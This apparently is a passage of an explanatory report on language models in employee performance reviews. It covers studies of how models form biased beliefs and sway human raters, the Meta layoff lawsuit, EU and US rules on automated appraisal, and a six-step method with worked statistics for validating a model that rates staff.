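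Wu and colleagues tested this by giving each group a 90% success rate in one job category and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed in a given job. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time and the worst 23.3%; random guessing would give 25% for each. When the game ran for 80 rounds instead, they named the best group 26.2% of the time.

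The task is nearly impossible, so these results look worse than they are. Even a player who divides 40 rounds equally gives each group only two or three tries per category. If that player then named the group with the best record, they would be right only about a third of the time, or about 39% of the time after 80 rounds. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence takes nearly 100 tries per group. The models were also asked to name a group, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that they held a firm belief.

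Still, the models learned nothing useful from twice as many rounds, although a player who explored evenly would have improved. With so little evidence, they should have treated the groups as roughly equal, but they clearly did not do so when hiring in the main game.

### Memory from one review to the next

A chatbot that keeps notes on employees has a history from which it could build such beliefs, unlike one that starts a fresh conversation for each review. Tech Brew cites an expert's concern that models with better memory could "over-index" on past behaviour.

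Appraisal records are full of small samples. Suppose ten equally good engineers each lead four projects a year, and every project has a 90% chance of success. Each engineer has a 34% chance of at least one failure during the year, and there is a 42% chance that someone on the team fails at least two projects. A manager or a model looking for the weak engineer will often pick one out, even though all ten are equally good.

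The formula from the typing study shows how little such a record should count. Suppose that engineers' true success rates do differ, with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance of true performance is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the variance due to luck over four projects is 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 4, or 0.0225. The weight on the engineer's own record is then:

w = 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0225) = 0.1

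The best guess for an engineer who succeeded in two projects out of four is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90%, or 86%. For one who succeeded in all four, it is 91%. The estimates should differ by only five points, although the records differ by 50. An engineer's own record would need to include 36 projects, or nine years' work, to count as much as the general average.

GPT-5 mini made this kind of adjustment almost perfectly for the typists when Rilke and Sliwka gave it the average and the standard deviation. The models in Toma City had neither. This suggests that an employer should have a system store counts alongside the average for the job, such as "two of four projects on time, team average 3.6". If the note only says "struggles with deadlines", a model that reads it a year later can't tell whether it is based on two projects or 40. Neither study tested whether better notes would prevent false beliefs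 about staff.

An Aima who isn't hired in the game produces no further evidence, but in a staff review, Ben keeps working after the model gives him a bad review, and his later successes can correct that first impression. The problem returns if his manager uses the rating to assign projects. Ben then gets routine maintenance and no chance to lead anything difficult, so there is no evidence at the next review that he can.

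The old note could also affect how the model reads new evidence. If the file describes Ben as unreliable, the model might treat a late report as confirmation and an early one as an exception. Wu and colleagues' game couldn't show this because each result was either a success or a failure, with nothing to interpret. Real feedback is vaguer and arrives months later, so a model has fewer results to overreact to but more room to interpret each one.

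Workplaces also have groups like the villages in the game. A model with access to many employees' files could conclude from two failed projects that people from the Leeds office are bad with clients, or that former contractors don't make good team leaders. Checks for bias by gender or race could miss this. The variety bonus rewards sharing out opportunities, so it could help a manager who uses a model to assign projects. It wouldn't work well for ratings, because a rating is supposed to describe what somebody did, and rotating the high scores among offices would make it less accurate.

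A model tested before anyone has used it has an empty memory. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) instead freezes an agent together with its memory, then has it make decisions about people from different groups, including about their pay. It uses existing categories such as race, age and religion, so an employer would have to add its own offices, teams and job histories to find a stereotype the model had picked up from staff files.

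## Who answers for the rating: human reviewers, employers and the law

Employers that use language models for appraisals usually promise that a person has the final say. Citi's head of total rewards told HR Dive that managers are "still fully responsible" for reviewing and finalising what the bank's tool drafts. JPMorgan's guidance describes AI as a "starting point", according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*. HR Katha's *JPMorgan Chase lets AI help write employee performance reviews* (2025) reports that the bank rules out using it for pay or promotion decisions. Software suppliers say the same about human responsibility. Aashna Kircher, who manages HR products at Workday, says in The Washington Post's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026) that "AI can't make decisions around people's performance" and that a person must remain accountable.

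A manager can accept responsibility for a rating without being able to tell that it is biased. The Washington Post reports that in Resume Builder's poll, only one in three managers who used AI to manage their staff had any formal training in it.

### Choosing candidates with a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a model's bias. They recruited 575 US adults online to choose job candidates for 16 occupations, and 528 provided usable data. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All the candidates were men, and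 their names and club memberships indicated their race.

Participants received no advice in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. One set was balanced, one moderately biased and one completely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the bias the researchers had found in three real document-ranking models.

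Since participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, one racial group always got two places and the other got one. This table shows how often the White candidates got two, next to how often the advice favoured them:

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
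| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Always favours White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favours the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without advice or with balanced advice. Biased advice shifted their choices substantially in either direction, and when the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the advice. When the bias was total, they resisted a little but still followed the advice in 85% to 91% of rounds.

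At least one non-White candidate got an interview in every round, so the 90% doesn't mean that non-White candidates got only a tenth of the interviews. If White candidates get two of the three places 90% of the time, each White candidate has about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-White candidate has about 55%, a large gap between equally qualified people.

The design made the advice easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could take the model's suggestion without choosing a worse one, and they had never met the candidates. A manager who has worked with Ben for a year knows things that could contradict a low score. But the bias would be harder for the manager to spot. The participants saw candidates of different races side by side, with the recommendations next to them, while a manager who reads a draft about Ben doesn't see what the model would have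 written about Ana for the same work.

The results may also understate the problem among careless reviewers. Wilson and colleagues dropped 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, but an employer can't exclude the decisions of its inattentive managers.

### What weakened the effect

Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. In this test, which many employers use in bias training, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Differences in speed are meant to reveal associations, such as between White people and high status. Participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs.

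This is weak support for bias training. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison between groups was. The figures also average over all rounds, including those without advice, so they don't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased model. The test may only have made them less likely to match candidates to jobs by stereotype.

Distrust of the AI protected participants better against some biases than others. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. When the completely biased advice matched the usual stereotypes, with White men in well-paid jobs and other men in low-paid ones, these participants' choices moved by only 4 points on average. When it went against the stereotypes, their choices moved by 49 points. They seem to have recognised the bias only when it was familiar. Neither hiring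 experience nor knowledge of AI in hiring made a clear difference, though these analyses were exploratory.

The 49 points are the more worrying figure for an employer, because few managers would think to check whether a model gives lower ratings to people who speak a certain dialect, make a sceptical remark about AI or work in the Leeds office.

### Writing suggestions that change the writer's opinion

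A model can also influence a rater before there is any score to accept or reject. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people read CVs from two candidates, Jennifer and John, for an entry-level financial analyst job. Participants wrote a short evaluation of each candidate using an autocomplete tool that ran on GPT-4o. They had to look at suggestions at least eight times but could accept, change or ignore them.

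The suggestions about John were always neutral, but those about Jennifer varied by group. One group saw neutral phrases such as "organized and responsible", another saw phrases more often used about women, such as "empathetic and caring", and a third saw phrases more often used about men, such as "decisive under pressure". Participants then rated the candidates, chose one to hire and recommended a salary for each.

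Participants' descriptions of Jennifer moved in the direction of the suggested phrases, and so did some of their judgements. They offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary than John when the phrases were neutral or stereotypically female, but the remaining difference was not significant when the phrases were stereotypically male (p = 0.278). Hiring choices also moved in the expected direction, but not significantly.

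The same phrases made participants trust Jennifer more as a leader but made them less willing to work with her. In an appraisal, a tool that made a woman sound more decisive might therefore help her get a raise but lower her teamwork rating.

Participants mostly didn't notice the steering and praised the tool as helpful and easy to use. This complicates the promise that managers have the final say, because a manager reviews a draft by comparing it with their own opinion of the employee, which the draft may already have changed. The tool in this experiment offered only short phrases, while Citi's writes the whole first draft.

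Liu and colleagues present their tool as a way to reduce bias, and the salary result partly supports this. But the tool suggested that Jennifer was confident and analytical because she was a woman, regardless of what her CV contained, so it has the same drawback as a hiring model that favours women. The researchers recommend telling users what the tool does, but it is unclear whether it would still work on people who know.

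### When managers call the model an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names and list them on the organisation chart. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group tested how this affects the way people check the agents' work. They recruited 1,261 managers and executives in HR and finance and gave them 20 minutes to review five documents that contained errors. According to Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had.

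The label made almost no difference across the whole sample. But among the roughly 23% of managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts, those who thought ALEX-3 had done the work caught about 16% fewer errors than those who thought a tool had done it. They were also more likely to ask someone else to check.

Wiles attributes this to a change in who is expected to check the work. People feel responsible for the mistakes of a tool they use, but when they delegate to an employee, they expect the employee to answer for the work. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers that when their company's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, the question is why Kevin made a mistake.

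The result needs confirmation. Krass reports 813 reliable responses, so if 23% of these came from companies with AI employees, each version had only about 60 such managers. A difference that shows up in one subgroup but not overall can easily be due to chance. The documents were also job descriptions and budgets, which have errors that a careful reader can find, whereas an unfair adjective in a staff review is harder to recognize as an error.

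Krass reports that 98% of managers in a control group asked for a second review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost. A company that adds a layer of review above the manager may therefore get less checking at both levels, because the manager and the second reviewer each rely on the other to look closely.

### Making raters justify their scores

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied a simpler remedy, making raters explain their ratings. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, had 247 students do an exercise and watch a videotaped simulation over two weeks, then rate the performance they saw. Those who had to justify their ratings rated more accurately. *Obliterating rating distortions* measured accuracy against ten senior managers' ratings of videotaped performances and found that accountable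 raters tended to rate good performers accurately instead of marking them down.

Having to justify ratings doesn't always help, because raters also care what their audience wants to hear. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, summarises experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People who had to answer to someone whose opinion they didn't know thought harder and in more complex ways. Those who knew the person's opinion moved their judgement towards it and were more inclined to rationalise decisions they had already made.

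These experiments did not give raters a model's score, which could turn the helpful kind of accountability into the harmful kind. Suppose Ben's manager must explain her rating to the head of her department. If she doesn't know what the head thinks of Ben, she has to review his work. If the company's approved tool has already given Ben a 3, she has a good idea that a 3 will cause no trouble and that she would have to explain why she disagrees with the system if she gave him a 4.

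A model can also write the justification for a score. A manager who once spent half an hour finding reasons can now get three fluent paragraphs in seconds, and the department head can't tell whether the manager's reasons or the model's came first. An employer that wants the benefit of accountability should ask for the manager's own score and reasons before showing the model's. If the manager then changes the score, the employer has both versions on file. This wouldn't stop managers from consulting a chatbot privately or remove their own biases, but it would show how often they change their scores after seeing the model's.

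### The case against Meta

A lawsuit in California shows how hard it can be to establish what a model contributed to a decision. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six employees sued under pseudonyms on July 13, alleging that the company used AI systems to score, rank and select people for dismissal, and that this disproportionately affected people on medical, parental and family leave.

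*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the complaint lists an internal chatbot called Metamate, agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, and productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity and screen content. It also lists dashboards of how much each person used AI, and AI-assisted review tools. The employees allege that these systems kept counting while they were on leave.

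Suppose someone averages 80 out of 100 on an activity measure during seven months at work, then takes five months of parental leave. If the system counts the leave as zero, their yearly average is 80 × 7 ÷ 12, or about 47, and a colleague who scored 60 all year would rank higher. Averaging only the months at work would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help someone whose disability lowers their keystroke count while they are working.

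Meta denies the allegations. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) quotes a company statement that people, not AI, made its workforce decisions. Linh Doan, a Meta HR director, said in a court declaration that business leaders chose whom to dismiss using documented, neutral criteria, including job level, location, skills, tenure and past performance ratings. Doan said leave and disability played no part.

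Both accounts could be partly true. If leaders relied on past performance ratings, and AI-assisted tools had influenced those ratings, the tools affected the selection even though people made it. We can't tell how much bias came in earlier just from knowing that people made the final decision.

The number of plaintiffs is not evidence of a disproportionate effect either. Meta had about 80,000 employees. If only 1% of them had recently taken leave, dismissing a tenth of that group at random would produce about 80 dismissals. Testing for a disproportionate effect requires comparing the dismissal rate of people who took leave with that of others in similar jobs, and Meta holds that data. Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) describes proof as the main difficulty for workers in such cases.

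Judge William Orrick refused in July to halt the dismissals. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits", but he did not find that the employees were likely to win, because the two sides' statements conflicted and nobody had yet tested Meta's. He reasoned that money could later make up for lost pay, health cover and shares. He left open the position of four employees on work visas, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to provide more information about them.

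There appears to be no public ruling yet on whether the allegations are true. In September, Starr's *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims* drew lessons from the suit about which evidence employees should preserve. The underlying claims are going to arbitration, which is usually private, so the public may never learn what role the systems played.

### What the laws cover

Some laws apply only when a machine decides more or less alone, while others look at the result and apply even if a manager signed the review. Many also name hiring and promotion without naming appraisal. This table shows the position in December 2026:

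| Law | Does it cover appraisal? | Who is answerable | What a worker can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by name; main duties postponed to December 2, 2027 | Developer and employer | Notice, and an explanation of a significant decision |
| GDPR (EU) | If an automated decision has serious effects | Employer | Human review, a chance to contest, information about the logic |
| Colorado, from January 1, 2027 | If it materially influences an employment decision | Developer and employer | Notice, an explanation, correction of data, human review |
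| California civil rights rules | If it affects pay, promotion or other terms of work | Employer and its agents | A remedy for discrimination |
| California privacy rules, from January 1, 2027 | If it replaces human judgement on pay, promotion or dismissal | Employer | Notice, information, and an opt-out or appeal |
| Illinois | If it affects promotion, discipline, dismissal or terms of work | Employer | Notice, and a remedy for discrimination |
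| New York City | Only when it screens staff for promotion | Employer | Notice and a published bias audit |

### European rules

The AI Act imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as "high-risk". In employment, these include systems meant to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, so the category covers appraisal as well as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

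Once the duties apply, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. It must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Developers must design their systems so that these people can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Wilson's participants showed this tendency, and even those who dismissed the advice as unimportant followed it when its bias was unfamiliar, so awareness may not be enough.

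The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow task or improve work a person has already finished. A tool that corrects the grammar in a manager's completed review could qualify. The exemption never applies to profiling, which EU law defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as performance at work, so a tool that scores employees doesn't qualify. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score staff could count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the developer's heavier duties.

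A worker significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. This right would help Ben find out that a model had summarised his colleagues' comments, but it wouldn't entitle him to a new rating.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer can make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the worker explicitly consents, and the worker can then usually ask for a human to intervene. The rule would probably cover a bonus that a system calculates and pays from a model's score, but it would not cover a draft that a manager rewrites.

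European data protection authorities have said that an employer can't avoid the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions through token human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case, known as SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a manager who nearly always accepts the model's rating might not count as a human decision-maker. No rule sets how often a manager must accept the ratings for this to apply, and a high acceptance rate could also mean that the model is usually right.

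### American rules

The United States has no federal law specifically about AI in appraisals, but its discrimination laws apply to decisions that use AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that look neutral but disproportionately burden a protected group (known as disparate impact), unless the job requires them. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the agency that enforces Title VII has dropped some of them. Ortutay and Olson point out that workers can still sue on their own and that several states have their own bans.

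The employer is normally the defendant in a Title VII case, and courts generally don't hold individual supervisors personally liable. So when a bank calls its managers "fully responsible", it is stating an internal rule that doesn't transfer its legal liability to them. Buying the tool from a supplier doesn't transfer that liability either, as the lawyer Peter Cassat told HR Dive. The supplier may also be liable. In 2024, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, proceed with claims that Workday was liable as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. That case concerns hiring, and the ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

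Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI decisions in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on notice, explanation and review after an unfavourable decision, and drops much of the original duty to prevent discrimination in advance. The state's attorney general enforces it, so workers can complain but can't sue under it. It would probably cover an ordinary annual review only if the review contributed to a decision such as a dismissal.

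California regulates automated employment decisions under both civil rights and privacy rules. The civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them, so a manager's signature doesn't exempt an employer. The privacy regulations apply only to larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A reviewer counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

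This definition requires more than a final click on "approve", but Wilson's participants might well have met it. They read the CVs, understood the recommendations and were free to ignore them. An employer could therefore avoid the privacy rules with a review process that passes on nearly all of a model's bias, although the civil rights regulations would still apply to the result.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in many employment decisions, including promotion, discipline and the terms of employment. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. The ban applies even if the model only contributed to the decision and nobody intended to discriminate. But the law gives workers no right to an explanation. If Ben's employer tells him only that it "uses AI in performance management," he won't know whether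 a model drafted his review or chose his score.

New York City's law is the narrowest of these. It covers tools that screen applicants for jobs or employees for promotion, but not a score that affects only someone's bonus. It requires an independent bias audit within the year before use. The city's rules also limit the law to tools whose output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion. An employer that describes a model's score as one factor among many can argue that the law doesn't apply. Employees must get ten business days' notice and can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

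Workers need records of what the model read and wrote, and of what the manager changed, to use whatever rights they have. California's civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years. The EU AI Act will require them to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for appraisals. If Ben suspects in December that his January review was unfair, the model's log could already have been deleted.

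## How an employer could validate a model that judges staff

Good records let a worker challenge a single rating. To find out whether a model is biased in general, an employer has to validate it, which means collecting evidence that its scores measure what the employer needs them to measure. Psychologists and regulators worked out how to do this for hiring tests long before language models existed.

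### What the existing standards cover

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME) publish jointly, treats validity as a property of a particular use of a score. A typing test could be valid for choosing typists but not for choosing their supervisor. The most detailed professional guidance for employers is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), whose current fifth edition dates from 2018. In 2023, SIOP added guidance on AI-based assessments for hiring and promotion. Under that guidance, scores should be accurate, consistent, fair and clearly related to the job, and there should be a written record of how the developer produced them.

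Both the *Standards* and the *Principles* treat almost any information an employer uses in a personnel decision as a selection procedure, so they cover an appraisal that helps decide a promotion. They offer less guidance on appraisals that only give feedback. They also deal mainly with using ratings to check hiring tests. A test developer typically checks whether high scorers later get good ratings from their supervisors, which makes the rating the criterion for judging the test. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) warned that researchers looking for specific guidelines on validating a criterion would be disappointed.

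The US government's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a procedure that disproportionately harms one race, sex or ethnic group as discrimination unless the employer has validated it. The guidelines cover promotion, demotion and retention as well as hiring, so they apply to an appraisal score used to decide who loses their job. It is less clear whether they apply to a score used only to set a bonus.

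The Guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, Justice Department lawyers advised the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will base decisions on race to avoid it. On this view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap in results and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

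That opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Guidelines were still in effect when it came out. Since then, OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has removed them from its own rules, and the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have completed the withdrawal.

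Employers have reasons to validate a model whatever happens to the Guidelines. State discrimination laws still apply, and even OPM kept its requirement that federal employment practices be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job. A company that uses a model's scores to set bonuses presumably also wants them to reflect people's work.

### Why past ratings are a poor criterion

Comparing a model's scores with the managers' ratings in last year's reviews is the easiest test, because the employer already has the data, but it rewards a model for copying the managers' bias. If Ana and Ben did equal work and their manager rated it 4.0 and 3.6, a model that repeated those ratings would get a perfect result, while the test would count both scores as errors for a model that correctly gave each of them 3.8.

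The same problem affects correlations. Suppose performance accounts for 25% of the variance in managers' ratings and the managers' own tendencies account for 55%, close to what Scullen and colleagues found. One model reads the managers' comments, and its scores are 20% performance and 50% managers' tendencies. Another reads only work records, and its scores are 60% performance and contain none of the managers' tendencies. If nothing else in the scores is related, the correlations are:

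| Model | With managers' ratings | With performance |
|---|---|---|
| Reads comments | √(0.25 × 0.20) + √(0.55 × 0.50) = 0.75 | √0.20 = 0.45 |
| Reads work records | √(0.25 × 0.60) = 0.39 | √0.60 = 0.77 |

An employer that chose the model that agreed more with past ratings would get the one that is much worse at measuring performance. Past ratings are more useful for finding cases to investigate. If a model gives a 2 to an employee whose manager gave a 5, somebody should read the employee's file.

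### A study in six steps

No existing standard describes a complete test for a language model that rates staff, but an employer could assemble one from existing methods and two new ones:

| Step | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use and the criterion | What a correct score would be | Professional standards |
| 2. Have people and models rate the same staff repeatedly | How much a score depends on the rater | Published study of essay marking |
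| 3. Make comments harsher or kinder | How far wording alone moves a score | New proposal |
| 4. Swap names and dialect | Whether identity changes a score | Published audits, mostly of hiring |
| 5. Shuffle the records | Whether the model reports patterns that don't exist | New proposal |
| 6. Set the severity and recheck it | Whether a 3 keeps the same meaning | Published study of essay marking |

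The essay study is *LLM Judges as Raters*. Nobody seems to have run the whole sequence on real appraisals, so an employer that did would learn about the method as well as the model.

### Step 1: fix the use and the criterion

A company with 300 customer-support staff might want a model to score managers' comments from 1 to 5 and count the score towards promotion. The company should first write down which jobs the score covers, which decision it affects, and what counts as good performance in those jobs. A study that supports using the score for promotions wouldn't justify using it to choose whom to lay off.

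The company then needs a criterion that doesn't come from the managers. It could draw 20 support cases at random for each employee, remove the names and have three experienced colleagues from other teams score them. It could also count how many customers came back with the same problem within a month. The panel might overrate polished writing, and the count depends on who gets the hardest cases. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, a model whose ratings agree with both is more convincing than one whose ratings agree with either alone.

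The company should also decide in advance what result would count as a failure. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any essay scores, and some of the predictions turned out wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that model runs are now so cheap that researchers can keep trying prompts until they get the result they want. A project team that has promised its director a working tool would be tempted to do the same.

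### Step 2: split the variance

In the second step, the company could choose 60 employees who each have two supervisors familiar with their work. Each supervisor would write comments and give a rating without consulting the other. Three models would then score each supervisor's comments separately, three times with each of three wordings of the instructions.

That makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 3,240 calls. At the rate Sunkavalli paid, they would cost about $13. Long reviews and newer models would cost more, but the supervisors' time would still be the main expense. Varying the instructions is worth the extra calls because *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found that small choices of wording or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

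The company can then divide the variance as in the 360-degree studies, with extra terms for the model, the wording and the repeat. If models differ mainly in severity, step 6 can correct the difference. If scores change between repeats, a lower temperature may help. In the essay study, the temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model. If models disagree about particular employees, neither remedy will help, and a person needs to look at those cases.

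The company can also use the two sets of comments to see how much of a supervisor's own view reaches the model's scores. Suppose the model's scores for the first supervisor's comments correlate at 0.60 with that supervisor's ratings and at 0.35 with the second supervisor's. The 0.35 reflects what both supervisors saw. The other 0.25, about 42% of the agreement, comes from the first supervisor alone. Before calling that difference bias, the company should ask both supervisors what they had observed.

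A sample of 60 employees gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.35 would run from about 0.11 to 0.55. With 200 employees, it would run from 0.22 to 0.47.

### Step 3: change the tone and keep the facts

The third step tests whether a manager's dislike of someone would lower the model's score through wording alone. An editor takes 50 real reviews and writes a harsher and a kinder version of each. For example:

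- **Neutral:** Ben finished three projects early and delivered the March project four days late.
- **Harsher:** Ben blew the March deadline by four days. Three other projects did come in early.
- **Kinder:** Ben finished three projects early and was only four days late with the one due in March.

A second person checks that all three versions contain the same facts. The editor should rewrite the neutral version too, because a model might give any edited text a higher score for reading more smoothly.

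Suppose the model gives the harsher versions an average score of 3.1 and the kinder ones 3.7. To tell whether it reduces, inherits or amplifies the bias, the employer needs human readers to score the same texts. If their averages also differ by 0.6, the model inherits the bias in full, and if they differ by only 0.3, the model doubles it. Each reader should see only one version of a review, since anyone who saw two would realise what the test was about.

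A model that gave everybody a 3 would pass this test, so the company also needs a fourth version in which the facts change, such as Ben missing three deadlines instead of one. If that lowers the score by only 0.3, the difference between a harsh and a kind tone affects the score twice as much as two more missed deadlines, and the model isn't fit to rate anybody from comments.

### Step 4: swap names and dialect

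For the name swap, the company should change pronouns and other clues along with the names. The number of pairs it needs depends on how much the differences vary and how small a gap it wants to detect:

pairs = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ smallest gap to detect)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a gap of the chosen size. To detect a gap of 0.2 points when the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the company needs (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2)², or 49 pairs. An exact calculation for a sample this small gives about three more pairs.

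Smaller gaps take far more pairs to detect. A gap of 0.05 takes 784, which is more reviews than this company writes in a year. Averaging several runs of each version reduces the standard deviation, so fewer pairs are needed. Suppose the variance of the differences is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the model answering differently on different runs. Averaging four runs cuts that part to 0.04 and the total to 0.13, so 26 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 0.2.

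A test that finds no significant gap doesn't prove that the model treats people equally. If 49 pairs give an average gap of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.19, the true gap could still be nearly 0.2. The company should set the largest gap it would tolerate and pass the model only if the whole interval stays within that limit.

Testing for dialect bias takes more care than testing for name bias because software can't simply swap one dialect for another. People who speak both dialects should write the two versions of a self-review, and the model should score them in separate sessions so that it never compares them directly. The company should also test details that standard audits leave out, such as a period of parental leave, a sceptical remark about AI or the name of a regional office.

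The same experiment is much harder to run on managers, because they would recognise a review they had already rated under another name. Each manager could see only one version, so the company would have to compare two separate groups. If managers' ratings of the same review had a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a gap of 0.2 would take 2 × (2.8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2)², or about 250 managers in each group. Few employers have that many, so a company may be able to measure its model's bias much more precisely than its managers' bias.

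### Step 5: shuffle the records

The fifth step is for systems that look for patterns across many employees or keep notes from one review to the next. The company removes the names from last year's staff results and randomly reassigns the results among the employees' files. Any link between performance and office, age or type of contract is then due to chance. The model reads the files and reports which groups, if any, perform better. Its instructions must allow "none" as an answer so that it isn't forced to name a group.

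Repeating this with 100 different shuffles shows how often the model reports a false pattern. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag a given characteristic in about five shuffles. If it checked ten unrelated characteristics each time, it would flag at least one in about 40 shuffles, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. A statistician would adjust for the number of checks, which would reduce the 40 to about five. A model that reported a pattern in 70 shuffles would be producing far more false patterns than the statistical test, even without that adjustment.

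As in step 3, the company has to rule out a model that passes by never reporting a pattern. It could plant a real difference in another 100 sets of files, for example by lowering the results of one office. If the model reports a pattern in 75 of these sets and in 70 of the shuffled ones, its reports are almost no evidence of a real difference.

If the system has memory, the company should give it the records one at a time, as they would arrive over a year. The company can then search the system's notes for general claims about a group, such as "contractors tend to miss deadlines". In shuffled data, any such claim is either false or true only by chance.

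### Step 6: set the severity and keep checking it

An anchor case is a review that a panel has already scored carefully, so that the employer can compare any model's score with the panel's. If the panel's average for the anchor cases is 3.2 and the model's is 3.6, the simplest correction is to subtract 0.4 from every score the model gives.

Sunkavalli tested how many anchors this takes. Averaged over the models, the typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points out of 1,000 without a correction, 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Thirty anchors therefore gave more than 90% of the reduction in error that 100 did. The remaining error came mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which adding anchors would not remove.

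Subtracting a constant doesn't help if the model also squeezes its scores together. Linear equating corrects the average and the spread at the same time:

corrected score = panel average + (panel SD ÷ model SD) × (score − model average)

If the panel's standard deviation (SD) is 0.8 and the model's is 0.5, a model score of 4.1 becomes 3.2 + 1.6 × 0.5, or 4.0, and a 3.1 becomes 2.4. Because the correction depends on the spread of scores, the anchors should include weak, average and excellent reviews. In the essay study, this method reduced the typical error to 154, but a more flexible method that matched the two distributions point by point raised it to 178 because it overfitted a small sample.

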